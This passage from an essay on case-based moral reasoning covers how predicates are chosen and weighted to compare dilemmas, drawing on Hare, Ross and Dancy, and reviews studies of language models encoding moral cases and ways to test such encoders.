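An encoder also has to decide how finely to divide the relevant facts into predicates (the granularity). Suppose someone replaces `death_side_effect` with `plan_works_without_victim`, `death_not_intended` and `victim_not_used`, and `death_as_means` with the opposites of those three. Each case now has eight predicates. PATIO now scores 5/11, or 0.45, against GUEST and 6/10, or 0.60, against TROLLEY, so the advice changes to throwing the bomb.

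These are the same scores that came from giving the original predicates a weight of 3. Splitting a predicate is therefore a way of weighting it, but it is harder to notice because every predicate still appears to count equally. Splitting `bomb` into `explosive`, `fuse` and `detonator` shifts the scores in the other direction, with PATIO scoring 0.78 against GUEST and 0.40 against TROLLEY.

A rule against redundant predicates would prevent some of this, but it might also remove `death_side_effect`, which is needed for the running cases even though it means only that `death_as_means` is absent.

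Splitting a factor into several affects the a fortiori rule less. Replacing one factor with three that always occur together never changes whether one set of factors contains another. A split matters only if the parts can occur separately, as when `serious_threat` is split into threats of death and threats of injury.

### Relevant to what?

The pilot and the owner of a suitcase each know why they are making a comparison. In ethics, we compare cases to find out what someone ought to do, and philosophers have several accounts of which features bear on that.

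R. M. Hare argued in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that moral judgements are universalisable, meaning that anyone who judges one situation must make the same judgement about every situation with the same universal properties. Universal properties are those that can be stated without naming a particular person, place or time. In his example, a man wants to have his debtor imprisoned but owes money to someone else on similar terms. If he thinks he ought to imprison his debtor, he must accept that his own creditor ought to imprison him.

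This rules out predicates such as `agent_is_Anna`. It also tests other features, because someone who thinks the colour of the guest's shirt matters has to accept the same verdict when wearing that shirt. But the requirement doesn't determine which features belong on the list. Shirt colour is a universal property too, and someone determined enough could accept that verdict. Hare used the word "fanatics" for people who would accept terrible consequences for themselves for the sake of an ideal, and he admitted that such arguments might not move them.

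W. D. Ross lists prima facie duties to keep promises, repair wrongs one has done, return favours, distribute benefits justly, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming others. A fact is relevant if it makes an act fulfil or violate one of these duties, so it matters whether someone made a promise, but usually not whether a restaurant was involved. Ross didn't claim that the list was complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, he also saw no use in looking for exceptionless principles about what to do overall. His list therefore suggests which features to encode, but not how to combine them into an overall verdict.

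The list alone is also too coarse to distinguish the running cases. In PATIO, GUEST and TROLLEY, the duty to help others favours acting and the duty to avoid harm opposes it. No other duty on the list clearly applies, so the three encodings would be identical. Ross could say that the duty to avoid harm is stronger in GUEST, but he would need a feature that isn't on the list to explain why.

A designer can instead take the features from a moral theory. A utilitarian needs to know only the consequences for everyone's welfare, and would act in all three cases. Someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect also needs to know whether the harm is a means to the good outcome. Each list has a rationale only for people who accept the theory behind it.

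Theories can still point to features an encoder might miss. Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, describe dilemmas with causal equations. In one dilemma, an overloaded boat will sink and drown all four people aboard unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea. That person dies either way, whereas the worker on the side track in the trolley case will live if nobody acts.

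The difference matters for Pareto dominance. One option dominates another if it is better in at least one respect and worse in none. Throwing the person overboard dominates doing nothing, because it saves three people and the person thrown would have died anyway. Diverting the trolley does not, because the worker it kills would otherwise have lived. Utilitarianism supports acting in both cases, but the Pareto principle requires it only on the boat. Kuhnert and colleagues predicted that people would find the boat case easier because the two principles agree on it.

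In an online survey, 60 people judged which of two dilemmas was harder to decide, assuming the aim was to save lives. A third dilemma, in which doctors can save either a pregnant woman or her triplets, has the same structure as the trolley case.

| Pair | Votes for the harder dilemma |
|---|---|
| Trolley or boat | 44 to 16 |
| Pregnancy or boat | 38 to 22 |
| Pregnancy or trolley | 30 to 30 |

The first result is clear. Kuhnert and colleagues report the second as significant at the 5% level, but an exact two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.052, just above that level. People's ratings of how much harder their chosen dilemma was did not differ significantly. The researchers did not test their second dilemma with the boat's structure, about a hijacked aeroplane, so something else about the boat could explain the votes. Telling people to aim at saving lives may also have made the boat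 case seem easier. People could also find one dilemma easier than another and still reach the same verdict in both.

The study nevertheless identifies a plausible candidate, `victim_dies_anyway`, which none of the running encodings contains. A program that uses these equations can derive it even if nobody listed it, but somebody still has to choose the variables. If PATIO and GUEST had the same simple equations as the trolley case, in which one person dies if the agent acts and several die otherwise, the equations would not show whether a death was a means or a side effect.

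### Does choosing the features settle the verdict?

If people need moral views to choose the features, comparing cases may only give them back the views they started with. Suppose GUEST and TROLLEY are the precedents for PATIO, and the encoder can use only one predicate. The encoder's choice then determines the verdict, because the program advises against acting if the predicate is `bomb` and advises acting if it is `death_side_effect`.

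The danger is greater when the predicates are themselves evaluations. In *Representations of moral violations*, Landy (2016) ran three online studies, each asking about 250 Americans to judge 25 acts that violated norms of care, fairness, authority, loyalty or sanctity. Depending on the study, participants said how wrong each act was, whether it would be wrong in a country whose people had agreed to allow it, and whether its bad effects were inherent or depended on circumstances.

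Conservatives tended to rate violations of authority, loyalty and sanctity higher than liberals did on all three questions. People who did better on a short test of analytic thinking mostly gave lower ratings. Landy concludes that Americans associate much the same features with moral violations (being wrong, wrong everywhere and intrinsically harmful) but disagree about which acts are violations.

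The predicate `intrinsically_harmful` is risky. Two encoders with different politics might disagree about whether it applies when an employee privately calls the boss an idiot, even though it sounds like a fact about the act. The program would then reach different verdicts on the same story, and each verdict might just match the encoder's own opinion.

The evidence for this is limited. The correlations with conservatism for those three kinds of violation were between 0.11 and 0.32, so many people don't fit the pattern. The studies also don't show whether disapproval leads people to see harm or the reverse. In the third study, ratings of wrongness and intrinsic harm had an average correlation of only 0.32, so people weren't simply using "harm" to mean "wrong". A designer could check for the problem by having people with different moral views encode the same stories.

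The charge of circularity is weaker when one list of features has to serve many cases. An encoder who gives `death_side_effect` and `death_as_means` enough weight to settle PATIO has to accept the result for LOOP too. That result goes against the students' average ratings, which is a reason to reconsider. The objection is to choosing premises for one conclusion and never testing what else follows from them. Having premises that settle the conclusion is not itself a flaw, since every valid argument has them.

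Goodman also supplied a good reply to this charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), he described the technique later called reflective equilibrium. He was writing about logic, where we amend a rule if it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. John Rawls gave the technique its name and used it in ethics.

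Someone building a case base could revise the features to fit the verdicts, or the reverse. If they start with double effect and find its verdict on LOOP unacceptable, they could switch to `act_moves_victim`. But in the boat case the crew moves the victim, so the new feature counts against saving the other three people. If they think the crew should act, they can add `victim_dies_anyway`. Someone more confident in the double-effect feature can instead give up their own verdict on LOOP, so two people can follow this method carefully and still disagree. GenEth prompts for a similar choice when two cases have identical encodings but different verdicts.

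The method also requires some independence between the features and the verdicts. Medin and colleagues describe a possible "hidden contract" in similarity experiments, in which researchers and participants share assumptions about what matters, so that similarity appears more stable than it is. An ethicist who supplies both the features and the verdicts may likewise bring the same assumptions to both, so verdicts from people who have never seen the encoding are a better test.

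### When a promise does not count

Reflective equilibrium can improve a list of features, but a fixed list with fixed weights works only if each feature counts in the same way every time. Most people assume that many features do. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, gives the example of a complicated case of adultery. We may be unsure how to judge it overall, but we think we know whether promise-breaking, deceit, love and happiness each count for or against it.

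The philosopher Jonathan Dancy rejects this assumption. He defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature that favours an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or may even be "a reason on the other side" (quoted in PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*). A promise is normally a reason to do what one promised, but may not be if it was extorted. Pleasure normally counts in favour of an act, but a torturer's pleasure seems to make the torture worse.

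Three verdicts about Anna, Ben and a lift home show the problem with fixed weights. Let P be the weight of a promise, T the weight of a threat, N the weight of having no other way home, and C the inconvenience to Anna.

| Situation | Verdict | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's brother threatened Anna until she promised Ben a lift. Ben could take the bus. | Anna need not drive him. | P + T < C |
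| Ben's brother threatened Anna, but she promised nothing. Ben has no other way home. | She should drive him. | N + T > C |
| Anna freely promised Clara a lift, although Clara could take the bus. Ben has no other way home, and Anna can take only one of them. | She should take Clara. | P > N |

The first two conditions imply that P + T is less than N + T, so P is less than N. The third requires the opposite. If all three verdicts are right, no choice of weights, positive, negative or zero, can produce them. The threat cancels the promise, but a sum must give the threat the same weight in every case, including cases with no promise to cancel.

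A combined predicate solves the problem. The encoder replaces `promise` with `promise_freely_given`, which is false in the first case, and gives the threat a weight of zero. With weights of 3 for a free promise, 2 for need and 1 for inconvenience, all three verdicts are correct.

The a fortiori rule needs the same correction. A threat favours neither side by itself, so an encoder might not record it as a factor. The rule would then require Anna to keep a promise extorted from her if a precedent required her to keep one she made freely.

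Free promises have exceptions too. A promise may not count if it was to help with a burglary, if somebody obtained it by lying, or if the other person has released Anna from it. Each exception requires a longer combined predicate or an additional one. Twenty features have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) subsets, and in principle each might need its own weight. A program with that many weights could reproduce any set of verdicts in which identical cases had the same verdict. Its formula alone would then give no reason to prefer one verdict over another in a new case, which defeats the purpose of using precedents.

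Most combinations presumably don't matter. With 20 features, 1,350 weights are enough if no interaction involves more than three of them. Another option is to treat the promise as the reason and the threat as a condition that stops it from being one, which Dancy calls a disabler. If each of the 20 features could disable any of the others, a designer would have to consider only 380 possible disabling relations. This assumes that features disable each other one at a time and always in the same way. Holism doesn't guarantee this, since a disabler might itself fail to work in some cases.

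### Defaults and constant reasons

Dancy goes further than holism and defends particularism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he argues that rational moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles, which are "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need. Extorted promises alone don't establish this, because they count against the principle that every promise is a reason but not against a principle that includes its exceptions. Particularists and their opponents disagree about whether anyone could ever finish listing those exceptions. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend "generalism as a regulative ideal", according to *Principled Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Such an ideal is something to work towards, which suits a designer who expects to keep revising the list.

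Other critics argue that some reasons always count the same way, either for an act or against it. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples are not ultimate reasons. A promise might matter only because breaking it would betray someone's trust, and an extorted promise may involve no trust to betray. Crisp finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. He also compares justifying an act to explaining an event. If a full explanation has to include all the relevant conditions, perhaps a full reason does too. On that view, the real reason is `promise_freely_given`, or a version with more conditions, and it always counts the same way.

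Cullity's *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* discusses a middle position, weak particularism, on which some considerations can switch between counting for and against an act and others cannot. A program could then give suffering a fixed direction and allow exceptions for promises. This seems more workable than treating every feature alike, but constant features tend to be abstract. An encoder can usually tell whether Anna said "I promise", but needs some moral judgement to decide whether she would betray Ben's trust.

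If no feature has a privileged status, Dancy's view seems to lead back to the ugly duckling problem. The colour of a guest's shirt could be a reason in some context, just as a promise could. *Turning on Default Reasons* calls this worry "flattening the moral landscape". Some particularists respond that certain features, such as promises, are default reasons, but the paper argues that most ways of drawing this distinction are either implausible or too weak to help. *Particularism and Default Reasons* (Väyrynen, 2004) argues that default reasons don't uniquely support particularism, so people who believe in principles can use them too.

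Default reasons are easy to write in a logic program. A rule can treat a promise as a reason unless the program can derive that something undermines it, so the encoder doesn't have to state in every case that there was no threat, lie or release. But this relies on a closed-world assumption about exceptions, meaning that any exception the program can't derive is treated as absent. If the encoder forgets to mention Ben's brother, the program will conclude that Anna is still bound by her promise.

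## Can language models write the encoding?

People who encode cases by hand can overlook facts like the threat from Ben's brother. They also work slowly, which is probably one reason the tests of MoralDM used so few cases. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text, can read a story and list the predicates in seconds. The story can be in ordinary prose, whereas MoralDM required someone to rewrite it in simplified English first.

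Usually, the language model receives a story with instructions about the output format and returns a list of statements. A separate, conventional program then checks the statements or compares them with stored cases. The designer can give the model a fixed list of predicates to mark as present or absent, or let it make up its own. A fixed list can't represent features that nobody foresaw, but a model that makes up its own predicates may write `throws` for one story and `hurls` for the next.

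The same encodings always produce the same similarity score. However, the language model's encoding of a story is not exact, and any mistake it makes in reading the story carries through to the verdict.

### What a solver can check

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a language model turn dilemmas into logical constraints. They wanted to train a smaller model to argue about moral conflicts, and needed conflicts with no easy compromise. Their encoder, Gemma-4 31B, read four nineteenth-century novels in pieces. For each dilemma it found, it wrote a premise describing the situation and two competing duties. The instructions include an example about a man who steals bread for a starving child, shown below in shortened notation.

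```
premise:  child_starving, not has_legal_means, bread_stolen
duty A:   if child_starving then bread_stolen
duty B:   not bread_stolen
```

A program called Z3 then checks whether a set of statements can all be true together. A dilemma passes if its premise is compatible with duty A and with duty B separately, but not with both at once. Of the 185 dilemmas from the novels, 156 passed (84%).

The example in the instructions would fail because its premise already states that the man stole the bread, so nothing he does can satisfy duty B. The same kind of fault appeared when a model invented dilemmas instead of taking them from novels. In a batch of 130, nine encodings were unusable, eight of them because one duty was impossible to fulfil even without the other. In another 20, the agent could fulfil both duties, so there was no dilemma. A solver finds such faults immediately, but a person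 reading hundreds of encodings could easily miss them.

Deleting `bread_stolen` from the premise repairs the example, but leaves a fault that Z3 can't detect. If we change the premise so that the man has legal means of getting food, he no longer has a dilemma, but the encoding still passes because no statement connects legal means with feeding the child. A better version, in the solver's own notation, makes that connection.

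```
(declare-const legal_food Bool)
(declare-const steals Bool)
(declare-const child_fed Bool)

; premise
(assert (not legal_food))
(assert (=> child_fed (or legal_food steals)))

; duty A
(assert child_fed)

; duty B
(assert (not steals))
```

The second line of the premise means that the child gets fed only if there is legal food or the man steals. If we change `(not legal_food)` to `legal_food`, the man can fulfil both duties and the conflict disappears, as it should. But somebody had to understand the story to write the second line. The solver has only the encoding, so it can't detect that a relevant fact is missing.

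The check is also fairly easy to pass. The instructions advise the model to write the duties as opposites, X and not X, when the values conflict. Any such pair passes unless the premise settles whether X is true, so a choice between eating soup and not eating it would count as a dilemma. The 84% pass rate therefore shows mainly that the model could follow the format. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that Z3 checks the encoding and not the narrative, and they don't report having human readers compare the encodings with the novels.

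The format also can't express that one duty outweighs another. PATIO, GUEST and TROLLEY could all have a duty to save the many, a duty not to kill, and a premise that saving the many requires an act that kills one. All three would pass, and nothing in their encodings would distinguish them. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest giving duties weights, so that a solver could look for the option whose violated duties have the lowest total weight. That would produce verdicts, but someone would have to choose the weights.

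### Structure mapping with a model's labels

A language model can also prepare stories for structure mapping, the method behind MoralDM's analogies. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called YARN that does this. The model first splits a story into short event phrases, such as "Johnny had too many projects". It then gives each event a general label ("workload"), a role that combines the type of event with whether it is good or bad for the main character ("struggle"), and a place in the plot ("main event"). It can also summarise each stage of the plot in one phrase.

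A separate program pairs the events of two stories one to one. It represents each phrase or label as a list of numbers and scores a match by how similar the lists are. Unlike the Structure-Mapping Engine, it doesn't need identical predicates, so `throws` could partly match `diverts`.

Khojasteh and colleagues tested two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on two sets of questions. In the first set, which has 360 questions, the model picks which of four very short stories is analogous to a given story. The second set has 1,096 questions, with longer stories and two options each. Some of its correct answers are near analogies, which resemble the given story on the surface, and others are far analogies, which don't. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with Qwen first and Llama second.

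| Method | Four options | Two options, near | Two options, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Language model alone, answering directly | 37 / 23 | 52 / 76 | 52 / 42 |
| Language model alone, reasoning first | 41 / 28 | 79 / 75 | 42 / 41 |
| Mapping of event phrases | 17 / 16 | 67 / 66 | 24 / 20 |
| Mapping of general labels | 41 / 42 | 67 / 64 | 46 / 46 |
| Mapping of general labels and roles | 46 / 45 | 63 / 62 | 47 / 45 |

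The labels clearly help. Without them, mapping finds less than a quarter of the far analogies, because a story with the same setting acts as a distractor, much as GUEST does when the target is PATIO. With them, it finds nearly half and beats the language models on the four-option questions, though nearly half is still fewer than tossing a coin would find.

One version of YARN beat guessing in every category of the longer stories. It reduced each story to a single phrase before comparing them, so there was no structure to map. The improvement must therefore have come from the summary, which the language model wrote.

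These errors would matter in ethics. One model changed a neighbour into a worker, and in another story it added a decision that the husband never made. A similar mix-up between Hana and Gus could turn self-defence into murder. The models also often misjudged whether one event resulted from an earlier one, and an encoder needs that judgement to decide whether a death is a side effect. The program that matches the labels makes errors too, and can score "reward for hard work" as very similar to "rejection after hard work" because the words are related.

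Larger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But YARN has no label for moral features, and Khojasteh and colleagues tested it on general narratives, so its accuracy on moral dilemmas is unknown. Some answers count as correct because they illustrate the same proverb as the original story, even though their outcomes are opposite. One-to-one mapping handles these badly. Moral precedents could cause the same problem, since stories about a kept promise and a broken promise can both teach that promises matter.

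### Who should reason over the factors?

Once a case is described as a set of factors, a language model could also compare it with other cases. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) tested this with artificial trade secret cases. Each problem had a precedent and a new case, both with four factors. The models received the factors, the side each one favours and, for the harder tasks, a hierarchy linking factors to broader legal concerns.

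The easiest task was to list every distinction, meaning a difference that weakens the argument for the precedent's verdict. These are exactly the differences that stop a precedent from applying under the a fortiori rule. Every model got all 253 problems right.

The next task was to decide how an advocate could use a given distinction. Suppose THREAT is the precedent and the new case has no identifiable victim. An advocate for disclosure can downplay the missing victim if the new case has `no_other_means` and that factor, like an identifiable victim, supports the concern that disclosure would protect somebody. If nothing in the new case supports that concern, an advocate for secrecy can emphasise the missing victim. Five models that reason at length before answering got between 65% and 92% of these problems right.

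Accuracy fell to between 11% and 34% on the hardest task, which was to list all the significant distinctions (those that someone can emphasise and nobody can downplay). A version of one model that answered without first reasoning at length got none right. A list with even one omission counted as wrong. The models date from mid-2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models generally produced more reasoning on problems they got wrong, so a long explanation is poor evidence that an answer is right. They suggest that the models get lost in unproductive analysis, but harder problems may simply require more reasoning and lead to more errors.

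An ordinary program computed all the correct answers by applying the rules. Someone designing a case base therefore has little reason to give this work to a language model when the factors and rules are already explicit.

Precedents are often still in prose. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues extended AA-CBR, the argumentation method with a default verdict, to handle these. A person lists the factors of the new case. For each precedent, a language model judges whether those factors cover everything in the description and, if they do, which of them the description contains. AA-CBR then computes the verdict. The researchers tested this on invented credit card applications described by up to ten factors, and compared it with giving a model all the cases in a single prompt.

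The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy as a percentage. Each cell has the result with rejection as the default first and approval second.

| Factors in the new case | Single prompt, no method specified | Single prompt, with AA-CBR's method | Model extracts factors, AA-CBR decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54 / 60 | 64 / 54 | 24 / 46 |
| 8 | 46 / 62 | 52 / 48 | 74 / 66 |
| 10 | 18 / 80 | 28 / 44 | 98 / 96 |

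Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that symbolic reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows. But the extracting method may have improved mainly because its hardest step, judging which precedents are relevant, became trivial. Only ten factors exist, so a new case with all ten covers every precedent, and a model that always judges precedents relevant is always right. When the new case has six factors, only about one precedent in sixteen is relevant, and the researchers found that the models called too many relevant.

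The test also defined the right answer as the one AA-CBR would give, and AA-CBR ignores which side a factor favours. When given everything in one prompt, the models sometimes counted the factors for and against approval, even when told not to. The test treated this as a mistake, although a bank might consider it more sensible. The experiment measured how well the models reproduced one method, not how good their decisions were.

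### Do models name what matters?

An encoder has to notice the relevant considerations before it can write them down. *MOREBENCH* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether language models notice them. Experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning about each of 1,000 dilemmas, and a second expert reviewed every list. More than a third of the criteria concern whether the reasoning identifies a relevant consideration or assumption. A language model then checked which criteria other models met in their thinking traces, the text a model produces before its final answer.

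Across 14 models, the traces met an average of 52.7% of the criteria about identifying considerations, according to the results table (the text gives a lower figure). Scores ranged from 32.1% for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 69.1% for a large Qwen3 model. In one dilemma about using AI in mental health care, a Gemini model left out the patients.

These scores probably understate what the models could list if asked. The researchers often had only a summary of the trace for commercial models, and longer traces have more chances to meet a criterion. The standard is also demanding, as even the best expert essays written for the study scored well below full marks, and the models date from 2025. But a program that compares cases can't use a consideration that its encoder leaves out, even if the encoder could have discussed it well when prompted.

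*MOREBENCH* provides less evidence on whether models leave out irrelevant details. Fewer than one in ten criteria describe something a response should avoid, and these cover anything that lowers its quality. The study does not score irrelevant considerations separately. This gap is important for similarity scores because a few extra details about the restaurant can make GUEST the nearest precedent for PATIO.

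Experts wrote essays defending opposite conclusions about the same 30 dilemmas, and the two sides' essays scored almost the same on average against the criteria. So people who disagree about a verdict may still agree on much of what an encoding should contain.

A different approach is to change one feature of a dilemma and see whether the verdict changes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) does this with 22 models and 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. Some versions stated the benefit of breaking the rule, others described suffering vividly, and others replaced strangers with people close to the agent. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, most by 5 to 15 percentage points.

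In a survey of 132 people covering 20 of the scenarios, the changes also shifted judgements, but people responded most to close relationships, while most models responded most to stated benefits. GPT-4o-Mini agreed with the majority in 65% of the original scenarios and one older model in only 35%, but the older model's responses to stated benefits and vivid suffering followed the human pattern more closely. These comparisons are rough because they cover only 20 scenarios, but they suggest that a model can give the expected verdict without responding to the features that affect people's judgements.

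### Predicates or vectors?

A designer could also leave out the predicates. Language models represent text internally as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and a program can compare two vectors u and v by the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Nobody has to choose a vocabulary, and a vector can reflect details that no designer thought to write a predicate for.

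The drawback of relying on vectors is that nobody chooses what counts as similar. YARN used vectors to map plain event phrases and found only 24% and 20% of the far analogies. Those vectors came from a small model designed to compare sentences, and the internal vectors of a larger model might capture more.

If dilemmas that share a moral foundation, meaning a broad kind of concern such as care, fairness or loyalty, have vectors that lie closer together, the vectors would be useful for finding precedents. But PATIO, GUEST and TROLLEY all concern harm to people in danger, so sharing a foundation wouldn't show which precedent should decide PATIO. To show that, the vectors would also have to reflect how the death comes about, and give it more weight than they give the restaurant.

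The two approaches also differ in what people can inspect. If a program gives PATIO the same verdict as TROLLEY because of `death_side_effect`, a person can read that predicate, dispute it, delete it and run the comparison again. With vectors, a person can see which cases are close, but needs further experiments on the model to find out why.

In one such experiment, Sauter and Schirmer identified a direction in a model's internal vectors associated with sensitivity to context. They could make the model more or less sensitive by shifting its vectors along that direction, so vectors can be investigated to some extent. But the researchers first had to decide which kinds of context to look for, and they took these from moral psychology. People still choose the features, though later than they do with predicates.

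Predicates written by a language model aren't fully transparent either. A person can compare them with the story, but can't tell from them why the model included one fact and omitted another. A sensible compromise would be to use vectors to find possible precedents and predicates to decide whether they apply, since a retrieval error does less damage if someone can see the retrieved case and reject it.

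### How to test an encoder

One test is whether independent coders, who can be people or models, agree on each predicate. Raw percentages can mislead when a predicate is rare. Suppose two coders each mark `death_as_means` in 10 of 100 stories and agree on 90 stories overall. Two coders who marked 10 stories each at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

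Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44, which is much less impressive than 90%.

In *MOREBENCH*, two experts judged whether responses met the criteria and reached a kappa of 0.75. This is good agreement on whether a text mentions a consideration, but the experts were given the list of considerations. None of these studies measured whether people and models would independently write the same encoding of a moral case.

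Another test is whether an encoding stays the same when someone rewords the story. The closest result comes from Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, who kept an invented application only if a model could recover its intended factors. When they later used the same instructions on the same texts, offering only the factors of the new case, extraction was about 80% accurate for relevant precedents. If an encoder is this unstable on unchanged text, rewording would probably make it less stable. Sauter and Schirmer cite earlier work in which models changed their moral judgements between paraphrases, but that work concerns verdicts, not encodings.

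Average accuracy also doesn't show which predicates change. With a weight of 3 on how the death comes about, PATIO scores 0.60 against TROLLEY and 0.45 against GUEST. If a new wording makes the encoder drop `restaurant` from PATIO, the scores become 0.67 and 0.36, and the advice stays the same. If it drops `death_side_effect`, they become 0.30 and 0.63, and the program advises against throwing the bomb. Both encodings are missing one predicate, but only the second changes the advice, so researchers should also report how often the advice changes.

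A model can become more stable without becoming more accurate. After De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained their smaller model on the dilemmas that passed the solver, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous scenarios, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. An encoder could likewise become more consistent while repeating the same mistake.

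Pairs of stories that differ in one relevant fact can reveal such mistakes. TROLLEY and LOOP, for example, differ only in whether the side track rejoins the main line, so a good encoder should change only the predicate about how the death comes about. Pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of a shirt, should produce the same encoding apart from any predicate for that detail.

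Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas come close to this, but Sauter and Schirmer used them to test verdicts. Researchers could reuse the dilemmas to test encoders, although they would first have to decide which changes to a dilemma should change the encoding. Replacing a stranger with the agent's child adds a new fact, while adding "terrified screams" may only make a known fact more vivid.

It is best to run all three tests on the same encoder, because each is easy to pass alone. If coders always returned the same fixed list, they would agree perfectly and paraphrasing would change nothing, but they would fail to distinguish TROLLEY from LOOP. An encoder that copied every word of the story would distinguish the two cases but fail the paraphrase test.

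The stories should also be new. Researchers can hide the verdicts from human coders, but hiding the accepted verdict on the trolley problem from a language model is much harder, because its training text almost certainly included many discussions of the problem. The model may write `death_side_effect` because philosophers usually mention that feature when they discuss the trolley problem, and then leave it out for an unfamiliar story about a hospital where it also applies.
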